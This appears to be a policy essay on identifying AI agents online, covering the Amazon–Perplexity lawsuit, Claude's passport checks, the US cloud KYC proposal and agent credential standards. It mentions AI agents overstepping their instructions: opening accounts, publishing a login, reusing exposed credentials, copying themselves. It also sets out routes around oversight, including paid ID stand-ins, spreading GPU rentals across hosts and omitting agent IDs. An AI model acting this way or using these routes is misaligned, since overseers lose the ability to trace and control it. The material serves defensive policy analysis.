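All of this would be easier if agents identified themselves. Some companies are developing signed requests that would let them do so, but websites still need a way to deal with agents that don't. Amazon has been trying to establish one through a court case about its online store.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's version of events. Amazon told Perplexity that all agents in its shop had to "act transparently" and that Comet's agent was not allowed there. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it.

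In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) then accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading Amazon's identification of the Comet AI agent" and said this interfered with its efforts to manage security risks. Amazon also complained that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience, for example by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. It sued four days later. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition. An undeclared agent makes fraud harder to detect, but Amazon also has a commercial interest in customers seeing its own pages.

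On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending a full decision) barring Comet's agent from shopping on Amazon. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the injunction on hold before it was due to take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the ruling to how Comet works. Comet runs on the user's computer, and its assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to do next. Only the user's browser contacts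 Amazon. The judges concluded that the assistant was a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

The court was also concerned that, under Amazon's argument, ordinary people could face criminal liability for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

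The ruling does not settle whether agents have to identify themselves. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says this was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to such agents. The judges deliberately kept their decision narrow, saying they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and leaving open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. A court could well rule differently on an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts a website directly from there. The coding agents that open cloud accounts often work roughly this way.

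According to a footnote in the ruling, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A website can therefore use its contract with customers to require that they identify their agents, as banks use theirs to require people to log in themselves. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman suggests that if users are the ones accessing the site, Amazon might have claims against them instead of Perplexity. Few people check a shop's terms before using an assistant, and Goldman worries that such contracts could accidentally get them into serious legal trouble. But he also understands why a company that has clearly refused an agent would expect the law to back it up.

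Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead. According to Constantin, Amazon also accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the accusation concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling. The lawsuit is still undecided as far as the public record shows, and the courts have not barred Comet from Amazon's store in the meantime.

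Amazon started blocking Meta's Muse the evening before it filed the new complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Muse users now see a message saying that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions they agreed to. Amazon can evidently recognise Muse without Muse identifying itself, at least for now, though its earlier block on Comet lasted less than a day.

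## Identity documents: Claude's checks and the US proposal for cloud providers

A company that can't tell from a browser whether its visitor is a program can ask to see a passport and a live face. An agent has neither, so a person has to supply them. Banks routinely make these checks, but companies that sell computing rarely do. In 2026 Anthropic chose to start asking some Claude users for identity documents. In 2024 the US government had proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers.

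A self-copying agent of the kind eggsyntax described needs a cheap server and a company that sells it access to a model. The US proposal covered server rental, and Anthropic's check covers model access.

### Who has to show a passport to use Claude

Anthropic introduced the check in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Persona, an identity-checking company whose customers include OpenAI, collects the documents. Anthropic may ask for them when a user tries to reach "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic doesn't name the capabilities or explain why it selects particular accounts for checks. This is frustrating for honest users, but publishing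 those details could help fraudsters avoid the checks.

The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Scans, screenshots and digital IDs don't count. Persona may also ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. By November Anthropic had added a check for organisations, which must give their legal name, address and registration number, and one person's photo ID.

Anthropic says it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. It has also presented the check as helpful to users. VOI's *Claude Can Ask for Official Identity* reports that a privacy policy in force since 8 July lets people whose accounts look fraudulent prove who they are, so that Anthropic doesn't have to block them immediately. This might help a student whose coding agent makes her account look automated.

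Geography is another motive for the check. Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* describes it as the latest of several steps to keep people in countries such as China, Russia and North Korea from using Anthropic's models. In late October, Russian passport holders began to report that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after they submitted their documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. An earlier version of its help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for banning someone after a check, so a person can prove their identity and still lose the account.

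The check shows that a particular person was present once. After she passes, her agent can keep using the account through an API token, as it would at AWS.

### People who show their passport for somebody else

In November, Russian media reported that people were being paid to pass Claude's identity check for others. Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, reports that middlemen charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles (about $50 to $63 at 80 roubles to the dollar). They recruit people, often on Russian building sites, who are citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where Anthropic offers Claude. The recruit uses a genuine document and gets part of the fee.

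The evidence for this is thin. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) credits the story to a Telegram channel called Baza, and Antipov gives the same price, so both reports may come from the same source. Nobody has said how many people have bought the service or how much the recruits earn.

A similar trade seems to exist for customers in China. Antipov's second article, *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026), describes a viral post whose author claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle to pay Indonesian villagers to take the check in person. No one has independently confirmed the story, but the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340 at 7 yuan to the dollar). The price depends on the Claude subscription that comes with the account,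 so it doesn't show how much the stand-in alone costs.

Sellers in neither country can guarantee that the account will last. Anthropic's regional rules depend on the user's location, regardless of the passport shown, and its terms forbid sharing an account. Buyers may therefore pay for a successful check and lose access a week later.

People hire stand-ins partly because faking a person's documents and face is difficult. According to Antipov, members of Chinese forums complain about the quality of AI-generated documents and warn that the sites offering them may be collecting customers' photographs. Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, across many industries, and found that 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated image. These figures cover only rejected attempts, so they would include a real worker holding a real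 passport only if something else revealed the arrangement.

Persona announced a tool in September for re-examining suspicious checks after they are completed. It could help, for example, if the same face appeared on many accounts, but Antipov could not determine whether Anthropic uses it.

### What $50 deters

On the forum Hacker News, one commenter predicted that the check would do nothing to stop determined groups, who would pay unemployed young Americans to take it for them. Someone replied that this would still raise the groups' costs and create new ways to catch them. In a later post, a commenter doubted that a one-time $50 gift card for a stand-in would matter much to someone about to spend thousands of dollars on the model. How much the added cost deters a group depends on what the account is worth to it.

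Suppose a stand-in costs $50 and some of the accounts fail before the buyer gets any use from them. Buying them pays only if:

share of accounts that work × value of a working account > $50

| Value of the account to the buyer | Profit if it works | Share that must work to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$45 | Cannot break even |
| $25 | −$25 | Cannot break even |
| $100 | $50 | 50% |
| $5,000 | $4,950 | 1% |

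The check should end most abuse of small free offers. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists a $5 free credit from Anthropic among the things resellers have collected in bulk, and nobody would pay $50 to get $5 of credit. Nor would anyone pay $50 for the $8 and $25 trials that Stripe's customers lost to fraudsters. But $50 is only 1% of the value of a $5,000 account. To deter buyers of such accounts, Anthropic would have to close more than 99% of them before they became useful.

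Getting past many providers' identity checks could also cost less than $50, because an account opened by a stand-in can be sold ready-made. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes websites that advertise accounts at AWS, Google Ads and other companies, including some TikTok accounts that appear to have already passed China's real-name check. A seller who registers accounts in bulk might spend much less on each one than a person who arranges a single check.

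The same $50 for a stand-in would slow the self-copying agents in the earlier illustration but not stop them. Each copy costs $120 to start and makes a profit of $12 a day. If every copy needed its own stand-in, the start-up cost would rise to $170 and growth before closures would fall from 10% a day to about 7%. With providers closing 5% of accounts a day, the number of copies would double in about 34 days instead of 14. If ten copies shared each verified account, the stand-in would add only $5 per copy and growth would hardly change, but one closure would remove all ten.

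Finding people to pass the identity checks may be a bigger obstacle for an agent than money. Opening a thousand separate accounts at one provider could require the faces of a thousand different people. Somebody has to find them, and each could cheat the agent, talk about the job or go to the police. Claude Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number when it wanted a PyPI account, so it could not have hired anyone either.

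A stand-in also hides who is using the account. An investigator who asked Anthropic for the name on it would be led to a building worker who had never used it. Qian points out that resellers can reuse the worker's face, for example to open fraudulent bank accounts, and leave the worker with the legal trouble. When a card check fails, the victim can at least dispute the charge.

### The proposal for cloud providers

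To learn who rents American servers, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules for infrastructure as a service, which is computing and storage that customers rent over the internet to run their own software. In the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (29 January 2024), the bureau noted that foreign attackers could rent a server, misuse it and quickly move to another, and that they could hide behind foreign resellers who might not record anyone's identity.

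The proposal implemented two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers and one from October 2023 about AI. Providers would have had four main duties:

1. **Identify foreign customers.** Each provider would run a customer identification programme and keep the records. Steptoe compares it to the programmes that banks run to prevent money laundering.
2. **Answer for foreign resellers.** A provider would have to make sure that foreign companies reselling its servers identified their own customers.
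3. **Report large AI training runs.** The provider would tell the department when it knew that a foreign person's purchase could allow the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks.
4. **Obey restrictions.** After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary could ban or limit accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers in a country that many attackers used.

The 2021 order covers foreign persons who "sign up for or maintain accounts" and people who sublet computing from somebody else. A company's name on a form may reveal very little, so, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* explains, providers would also have had to verify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

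To identify its foreign customers, a provider must first work out which customers are foreign. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the proposal as requiring providers to track every customer's identity and verify it for foreign customers. Americans would therefore also have had to answer some questions, at least to show that they weren't foreign.

The department could exempt a provider, a foreign reseller or a type of account. To get an exemption, a provider would describe in writing how it followed good security practice to deter abuse. For agent customers, this might have been the most useful part of the proposal, since it would have rewarded hosts for watching what accounts did. A host that shuts down a phishing server within an hour arguably protects the public better than one that has a passport on file but never monitors the account. Some commenters on an earlier draft opposed all exemptions,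 which they thought defeated the purpose of the 2021 order.

### Objections, and what happened to the rule

Companies and others had sent the department 21 comments on that earlier draft in 2021. Most of those who discussed cost expected it to be substantial. Some warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds. Others doubted that the checks would work, since skilled attackers know how to get around them. The stand-in trade supports those doubts, although it involves an AI company's check rather than a cloud provider's.

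After the full proposal, the i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, wrote that it had "grave concerns". It found "a number of fatal flaws" and expected the rule to harm companies, the privacy of users around the world and ultimately US national security. The group represents firms that would have paid for the checks, so its forecast deserves some caution. But if the rule sent foreign customers to less cooperative hosts, American investigators could end up knowing less.

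The department accepted that at least some providers would face costs, and said it had taken their size and risk into account. Providers would have had a year to comply once the rule became final, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

The department does not appear to have finished the rule. In February 2026, a tracking site's entry for the proposal, the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), listed no final version. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI, which had been the basis for the reports on training runs and most of the duties on resellers. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term, so the basic identity check still had a legal basis.

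The Remote Access Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would extend export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet. Providers would find it hard to apply those controls without knowing who their customers were, although the bill isn't itself an identification rule.

### An agent as a foreign customer

The proposal covers foreign persons, and an agent is not a legal person, so when a French developer sends an agent to rent an American server, the customer is the developer. She would spend a few minutes showing her documents once, and the agent would do the rest. The host might lose some sales to people whose agents went elsewhere. If a platform had already vouched for her, as Stripe does at Cloudflare, the host would want to rely on that. The 2021 order left some room for this by telling the department to consider what identifying information providers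 already had.

The check would do much less about an agent that exceeds its instructions. It would not have reduced the DN42 bill, because AWS already knew whom to charge. GitHub, PyPI and most of the other services where Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts don't rent out servers, so the proposal probably would not have covered them. If PyPI had required a passport and a selfie, that might well have kept Mythos 5 out. But it would also have burdened every volunteer who publishes a free Python package, and an agent could have avoided it by using somebody's exposed login, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

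The check would have its clearest effect on an agent that has no answerable principal. A host that identified customers properly would find nobody to identify and would have to turn the agent away. Hosts that rent servers to any wallet with enough USDC would have had to ask every customer whether they were foreign if the hosts were American, because a wallet address doesn't reveal this.

The agent could still rent servers by paying a stand-in or by using a host outside the United States that does not resell American servers. An American stand-in might be especially useful, because the duty to verify documents covered only foreigners. The proposal might also have missed agents whose principal set up an ordinary American company and then disappeared. In either case the host would have a name on file, but the person behind it might know nothing about the agent.

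### When somebody resells the computing

When a server is resold, the original provider may not know who uses it, even if every reseller has shown identification. To address this, the US proposal would have treated American resellers as providers and made American companies stop supplying foreign resellers that failed to make the required reports on AI training.

A chain of resellers can be long. Suppose an American company rents 100 servers to a reseller in Singapore, which rents ten of them to a small host in another country, which sells them by the hour to agents. The American company can inspect the reseller's identification programme, but to learn who used one server for an hour, it has to ask both the reseller and the host. The host might have kept poor records or not reply. The American company could then cut off the reseller, but this would also cut off the customers of the other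 99 servers.

Anthropic has a similar problem with access to its models. Qian describes an economy of "transfer stations", services that buy access abroad and pass on requests from users in China. Anthropic sees the station's account and network address, but not the person who wrote the request. If it bans the account, the operator can replace it within hours. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson, says in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* that the company also works to detect and disrupt these networks.

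Buyers also can't be sure which model they are using. Qian cites researchers who audited 17 such services and found that some supplied a different model from the one they advertised. On a medical test, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while Google's own service scored about 84%. An agent that ran on a model from one of these services might perform much worse than its owner expected, and neither the agent nor the owner could easily tell why.

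Transfer stations would be an obvious supplier for an agent that had to avoid identity checks. But they are poorly suited to long-term use, because their accounts keep getting closed and the operator can read everything the agent sends.

### A threshold for large training runs

Cloud providers could limit the burden of identity checks by applying them only to large purchases. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed this for providers of AI computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The government would set a threshold high enough to exempt developers who were not working on the most advanced models, and would adjust it as technology improved. For purchases above the threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to design the scheme with industry and to seek agreement with other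 countries, since customers could otherwise avoid the checks by going abroad.

The scheme suits its purpose, because training a leading model takes so much computing that few customers could do it unnoticed. Self-copying agents could run on far less. The 2023 order used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for a training run. An H100 GPU can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so the 24 GPUs needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro could do about 2.4 × 10¹⁶. Even at full speed, they would take more than 130 years to reach the threshold.

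A thousand groups of agents renting 24 GPUs each would together reach it in about 48 days. By then they would be spending nearly $1.6 million a day, but no single rental would look unusual. If the groups used different hosts and names, each provider would see a customer with three servers. Someone would have to combine the providers' records to notice the total, and neither proposal was mainly designed for that.

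Even adding up the rentals would not be enough under the 2024 proposal, because its reporting duty concerned training. An agent that runs an open-weight model uses one that somebody else has already trained, so it could make a hundred copies of itself without starting a training run.

The duty to identify foreign customers would have been a better fit, since it did not depend on large training runs. It would have covered an agent renting a $5 server, but providers would also have had to check many harmless customers renting similar servers. A threshold based on the total computing a customer rents, for any purpose, might be a reasonable compromise. It would catch a system that was growing large under one name and leave smaller ones to abuse detection.

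### Passports in storage

Geudens (2026) argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that compulsory checks create collections of identity documents that attract thieves. Customers can change a stolen password, but not their date of birth or face. In 2025, criminals bribed overseas support staff for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and obtained customers' contact details, account balances and images of their identity documents.

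The wider use of AI strengthens this objection. A thief who has a passport image and several photographs of its owner could use AI to make a convincing fake, which might pass another company's identity check.

Anthropic has tried to limit the risk. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic views them there when necessary, such as to decide an appeal, without copying them. Anthropic promises not to train models on them, and its contracts restrict how its fraud-prevention partners may use the data. These measures should leave a thief fewer places to look. They would help less against a bribed employee, because someone who reviews appeals has to be able to see the documents.

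Checking fewer people lowers the risk of passport theft because there are fewer passports to steal. Anthropic's selective checks therefore carry less of this risk than a rule covering every foreign customer of every American host. A large cloud company can afford a good security team, but a host with four employees and $5 servers would probably buy identity checks from a firm like Persona. A few such firms might end up with copies of millions of passports.

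Defenders of identity checks can reply that victims of fraud lose privacy too, and that a phishing server rented under a false name may collect more personal data in a week than its host ever would. This argument is fair where the check stops the server, but it is weakest where a fraudster can hire a stand-in for $50, because the host then stores honest customers' documents without stopping the phishing server.

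## Identifiers and signed credentials for agents

A provider that checks a passport learns who opened an account, but little about the agent that then uses the account for a year. Several groups have proposed that agents carry their own credentials, which a provider could check each time an agent makes a request.

A developer might tell her coding agent to rent a small server for a month and spend no more than $40. A hosting company that has never dealt with her or the agent would want to know which agent is asking, who it works for, what she has allowed it to do, and whether the request came from that agent. It may also want some assurance that a person is involved. No single proposal covers all of this, so the host would have to combine several.

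### Which agent is asking

A model's name is a poor identifier because many people may be using the same model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of an AI system instead. An instance is roughly one user's session, with its own instructions and history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance record.

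The ID would contain a unique string, which could be as simple as the system's name followed by an instance number. It would also contain or link to information a stranger might need, such as a description of the model, a list of earlier incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one started or was started by.

Those links matter when an agent delegates work to other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent starts several sub-agents at different AI companies and has them make scam calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that the police might also trace the calls to the user through network addresses, but more slowly.

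The company that runs the agent would normally issue the ID, since it can see when a user starts a new session. People who run agents on their own machines would need another issuer. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates that secure websites use. A similar service would let small users get IDs, but its operator would probably know very little about them.

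An agent's ID doesn't have to show the user's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such IDs to car licence plates, which anyone can write down but only some authorities can trace to an owner. For agents, a trusted intermediary could hold the users' names and release one when there is a good legal reason. Under this system, the moderator of the German wiki who had to deal with 3,700 usernames would have had one company to contact.

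An ID could also carry certificates, such as an auditor's statement that a person reviews the agent's actions. But certificates can be unreliable. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often skipped the checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite research that found sites with its certificate significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Untrustworthy sites may have had more reason to seek certification.

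### What the developer allowed

An agent ID doesn't tell the host whether the developer wanted a server. For that, the host needs evidence of her permission.

Many websites let people sign in with a Google account. A common standard for this is OpenID Connect, in which a company such as Google, the OpenID provider, confirms to another site who the user is. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend the standard to agents with three tokens, which here means signed digital records:

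1. The user ID token comes from the OpenID provider and identifies the developer, as it would at an ordinary login.
2. The agent ID token describes the agent. It contains a unique identifier and can list the agent's abilities and limitations.
3. The delegation token carries the developer's own signature. It contains a digital fingerprint of each of the other tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It also states what the agent may do, when the permission ends, and where a provider can check whether she has withdrawn it.

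In this example, the delegation token might let the agent rent one machine from this host for up to $40 before the end of January. The host checks all three tokens and enforces the limit itself. If the agent asks for five more machines, the host refuses, whatever the agent's reasons. A payment mandate works similarly, but a delegation token can also cover actions that cost nothing, such as opening a free account. The host still has to measure use quickly, or the $40 limit will fail for the same reason AWS's budget alerts do.

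The developer would probably prefer to state her limits in plain language. South and colleagues think plain-language limits are too unreliable to enforce, since a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things and an attacker may be able to persuade a model to ignore its instructions. They suggest that a model translate her limits into precise rules, which ordinary software enforces after she reviews them. She might approve a bad translation without noticing, especially if the agent asks for approval ten times a day.

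A limit that the host can check could also matter in a dispute. Under the law of agency, a principal can be responsible for something an outsider reasonably believed the agent was allowed to do, even if the principal never allowed it. Courts' application of this rule to AI agents is uncertain, but a host that read a $40 limit and then accepted a $400 order would have trouble arguing that it reasonably believed the order was allowed.

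The permission is harder to check when agents hire each other. If the coding agent asks another company's agent to rent the server, the host has to verify two steps of delegation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the standard, requires a provider to check the whole chain and allows each step only to narrow the permission. The coding agent could authorize another agent to spend $20 of its $40, but not $60. As with payment mandates, somebody would also have to keep a running total, or the coding agent could authorize five helpers to spend $40 each.

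*AI Identity* (April 2026) reviewed existing standards and found large gaps. OAuth, which Cloudflare uses to connect existing accounts, is designed for cases where a person is present to consent and one program acts at one service. Agents therefore tend to reuse the person's token or a broad API key, so the provider can't tell who acted.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has addressed parts of this problem. Its "on-behalf-of" method exchanges the user's token for another, so the agent doesn't have to impersonate her. Another of its standards, CIBA, lets a person approve on her phone a request made on another device, which would suit an agent working in the background. But the review found no widely used token that carries a verifiable chain of delegation. NIST, the US standards agency, was also at an early stage in February 2026, when it asked for comments on a concept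 paper about identity and authorization for software and AI agents.

### Whether the request is genuine

Anyone could copy an agent's ID into their own request. Web Bot Auth addresses this by having agents sign their web requests, and it has gained more support from large internet companies than the other proposals.

Like a payment mandate, it relies on a key pair. The owner signs messages with a private key, which stays secret, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to produce one.

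Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The developer's order would go roughly like this:

1. The company that runs the coding agent creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website.
2. The agent sends its order to the host. Its software adds the address of the public key, the times when the signature begins and expires, and the signature itself.
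3. The host fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the host treats the key's address as the agent's identifier. It can record that address, limit its requests or block it.

Websites now identify agents largely by network address, which can change when an agent moves to another cloud provider, and by the name a program gives for itself, which anybody can copy. A signature is more reliable than either, but a valid one proves only that somebody with the right private key signed the request. The agent may still be malicious or acting without permission, and its operator can abandon one address and set up another.

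The signature will normally identify the company that runs the agent, so the host needs something else to identify the developer. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them to track those people. Their draft also leaves delegation to other standards.

A host has to check which parts of the request the signature covers. The minimum signature covers the host's name and the key's address but not the order, so someone who intercepted the request could reuse the signature for a different order at the same host until the signature expired. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. A careful host would also require the signature to cover a hash of the order, which is optional in the draft.

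### Whether there is a person

One person with a script could register thousands of agents, each with a valid ID and signature. Some hosts mainly want to know how many people are behind their new accounts.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove that they are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that a person exists and gives them only one credential. The person can then use it on different websites, with a separate pseudonym for each.

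This would suit companies that give away free trials. The user who opened more than 86,000 accounts at an AI company could have claimed only one trial per credential, without the company needing anyone's passport. If GitHub had allowed only one account per credential, the Mythos 5 agent in the UK test would have needed credentials from two people to act as both author and reviewer there.

South and colleagues suggest combining personhood with delegation. The developer would prove that she is a person and then delegate to her agent, so the host would know that the agent works for a real person. That may be enough for a free account, but a host that wants to recover a debt needs her name, and a credential that hides it from websites also hides it from the host.

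People can also sell the use of their credentials. The middlemen who find stand-ins for Claude's identity check could presumably arrange these sales too, though a seller with only one credential could not sell its use repeatedly for the same website.

### ERC-8004, a registry anyone can join

An agent like Automaton may have a wallet but no signed-in user and no company willing to vouch for it. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing such agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), it dates from August 2025 and has three registries. One lists agents and how to reach them, another collects ratings from those who have dealt with them, and the third records independent checks of their work.

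*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each entry in the identity registry is a token that its owner can transfer. An owner can therefore easily move an agent to a new wallet, but could presumably also build up good ratings and then sell the identity to a fraudster, who would look like an established customer until the first complaints arrived.

The registry went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, and anyone can register. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey that has since added data from the registry, observes that an entry means little if it costs little to create. It found that people inflate the number of entries in two ways. Some use many wallets to register one agent each, probably in the hope of free tokens. Others register dozens of agents from one wallet. A limit of one agent per wallet would stop only the second group.

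*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites one study that found many registrations were placeholders and another that found the evidence of real use came mostly from a small subset of agents. A host could reasonably give some weight to a registration with a long history of paid bills. It can learn very little from a new registration, and it may not be able to trace even an old one to a principal.

### The server starts sending spam

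Suppose the host accepted the developer's agent, and three days later somebody reports that the server is sending phishing emails. With an agent ID, a delegation token and a signed order on file, the host could respond like this:

1. It shuts down the server, which it could do without any of these credentials.
2. It looks up the order. The signature leads to the company that runs the agent, the agent ID to the particular session, and the delegation token to the developer's login.
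3. It refuses any further request under that delegation token and reports the agent ID to the company.
4. The company reads the session's records, stops the agent and marks the ID as withdrawn. Other hosts that check the ID will then refuse the agent as well.
5. The company contacts the developer. If the police need her name, they ask the company or the OpenID provider.

The fourth step is the main improvement over an ordinary account. A host that cancels an API token stops the agent only at that host, so the agent can try another. With a shared ID, a complaint from one host can protect other hosts that check the ID.

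The company's records also matter because the developer may have done nothing wrong. Someone could have taken over her agent by planting instructions on a web page, in which case the host would have identified her but not the attacker.

How much the host learns in the last step depends on how carefully the OpenID provider checked the developer's identity. If she signed up for a free email account under an invented name, the host can trace her only to that account, and her payment card is probably a better lead. A host that accepts tokens from many OpenID providers has the same problem that Cloudflare has with its orchestrators, because a fraudster will choose the least careful one.

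### Agents that carry no identifier

An agent that wants to hide can leave out its ID and pretend to be a person. These schemes therefore work only if providers treat unidentified agents worse than identified ones.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a provider could limit how fast unidentified agents make requests while still serving them, and let agents with IDs skip the CAPTCHA. It would require an ID only where an agent could do serious harm, such as for large payments or phone services that reach real people. Their 2025 paper also proposes separate entrances for agents, with simpler pages and higher limits, which a provider could close in an emergency without shutting out people. They warned that these entrances might not be useful for long, because agents would have less reason to use them once they could use ordinary websites well, and by 2026 many agents could.

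The benefit depends heavily on how many honest agents take part. The imaginary host in the earlier illustration of bot detection flagged 900 abusive signups a day. When agents made 40% of honest signups, it also flagged 39,600 honest ones. Suppose the host can now set aside every agent with a valid ID, and no abuser has one:

| Honest agents with a valid ID | Honest agents still flagged | Flagged accounts that are abusive | Reviewers needed |
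|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39,600 | 2% | 253 |
| 50% | 19,800 | 4% | 129 |
| 90% | 3,960 | 19% | 30 |
| 99% | 396 | 69% | 8 |

Even when half of honest agents have IDs, a host that blocks all agents without one turns away 22 honest customers for each abuser. A missing ID is a useful sign of abuse only when nearly every honest agent has an ID. In their draft, Meunier and Major also warn websites that they can't infer anything about the sender from an unsigned request.

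Of the 30 agents examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI for 21 of the 30, and six were set up to resemble an ordinary person using Chrome. More agents have probably begun signing since then. Google is introducing signatures gradually and recommends that websites keep their older checks, according to the marketing agency TechWyse.

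Companies that protect websites have moved faster. AWS (2025) announced in November that its firewall would automatically allow verified agents. Akamai lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block them. These products control visits to websites and don't let an agent open a cloud account by signing its request.

Treating identified agents better also gives abusers a reason to get IDs. Suppose the imaginary host lets unidentified customers use $5 of computing before their first payment and identified agents $100. If 90 of the 900 abusers get IDs, they can take up to $9,000 a day and the other 810 can take $4,050, compared with $4,500 for all 900 when everyone had the $5 limit. The host should therefore raise the limit only for IDs whose issuers can find the principal or will cover the loss.

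Some honest agents also have a reason to avoid identifying themselves. If Meta's Muse signed every request, Amazon could block it more easily than it does now. An ID helps an agent with a hosting company that wants its business, but can hurt it with a shop that prefers human customers.

Links between agents also work poorly against the self-copying agents that eggsyntax described. In principle, a provider that found one copy could follow its ID to all the others. But these agents copy themselves by moving a few text files into a new session, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user can avoid the link by copying text by hand. The company that supplies the model could compare sessions for suspiciously similar text, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and would reserve it for high-stakes cases.

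*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without requiring it to register beforehand. An investigator puts a distinctive word or idea, called a canary, into text the agent will read. The company that runs the agent then searches its records for the session containing the canary. Simple word canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody was trying to avoid them. Canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing, and an operator who filtered them out also made the agent worse at its task. The method could help a website that has noticed a strange visitor and can guess which AI companies to ask. It would fail with an agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented GPU, because no company would have records to search.

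### Stolen keys

Signing keys should be harder to steal than API tokens. A program sends its API token with each request, so the token can end up in a log or on a public web page. A signed request contains the signature but not the private key.

An agent that can read its private key could still publish it, as the Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login for others to use. It is safer to keep the key in a separate vault like those described in *AI Identity*, which hold an agent's credentials and give the agent only a reference to them. An attacker who takes over the agent can then misuse the credentials for a while but can't copy them.

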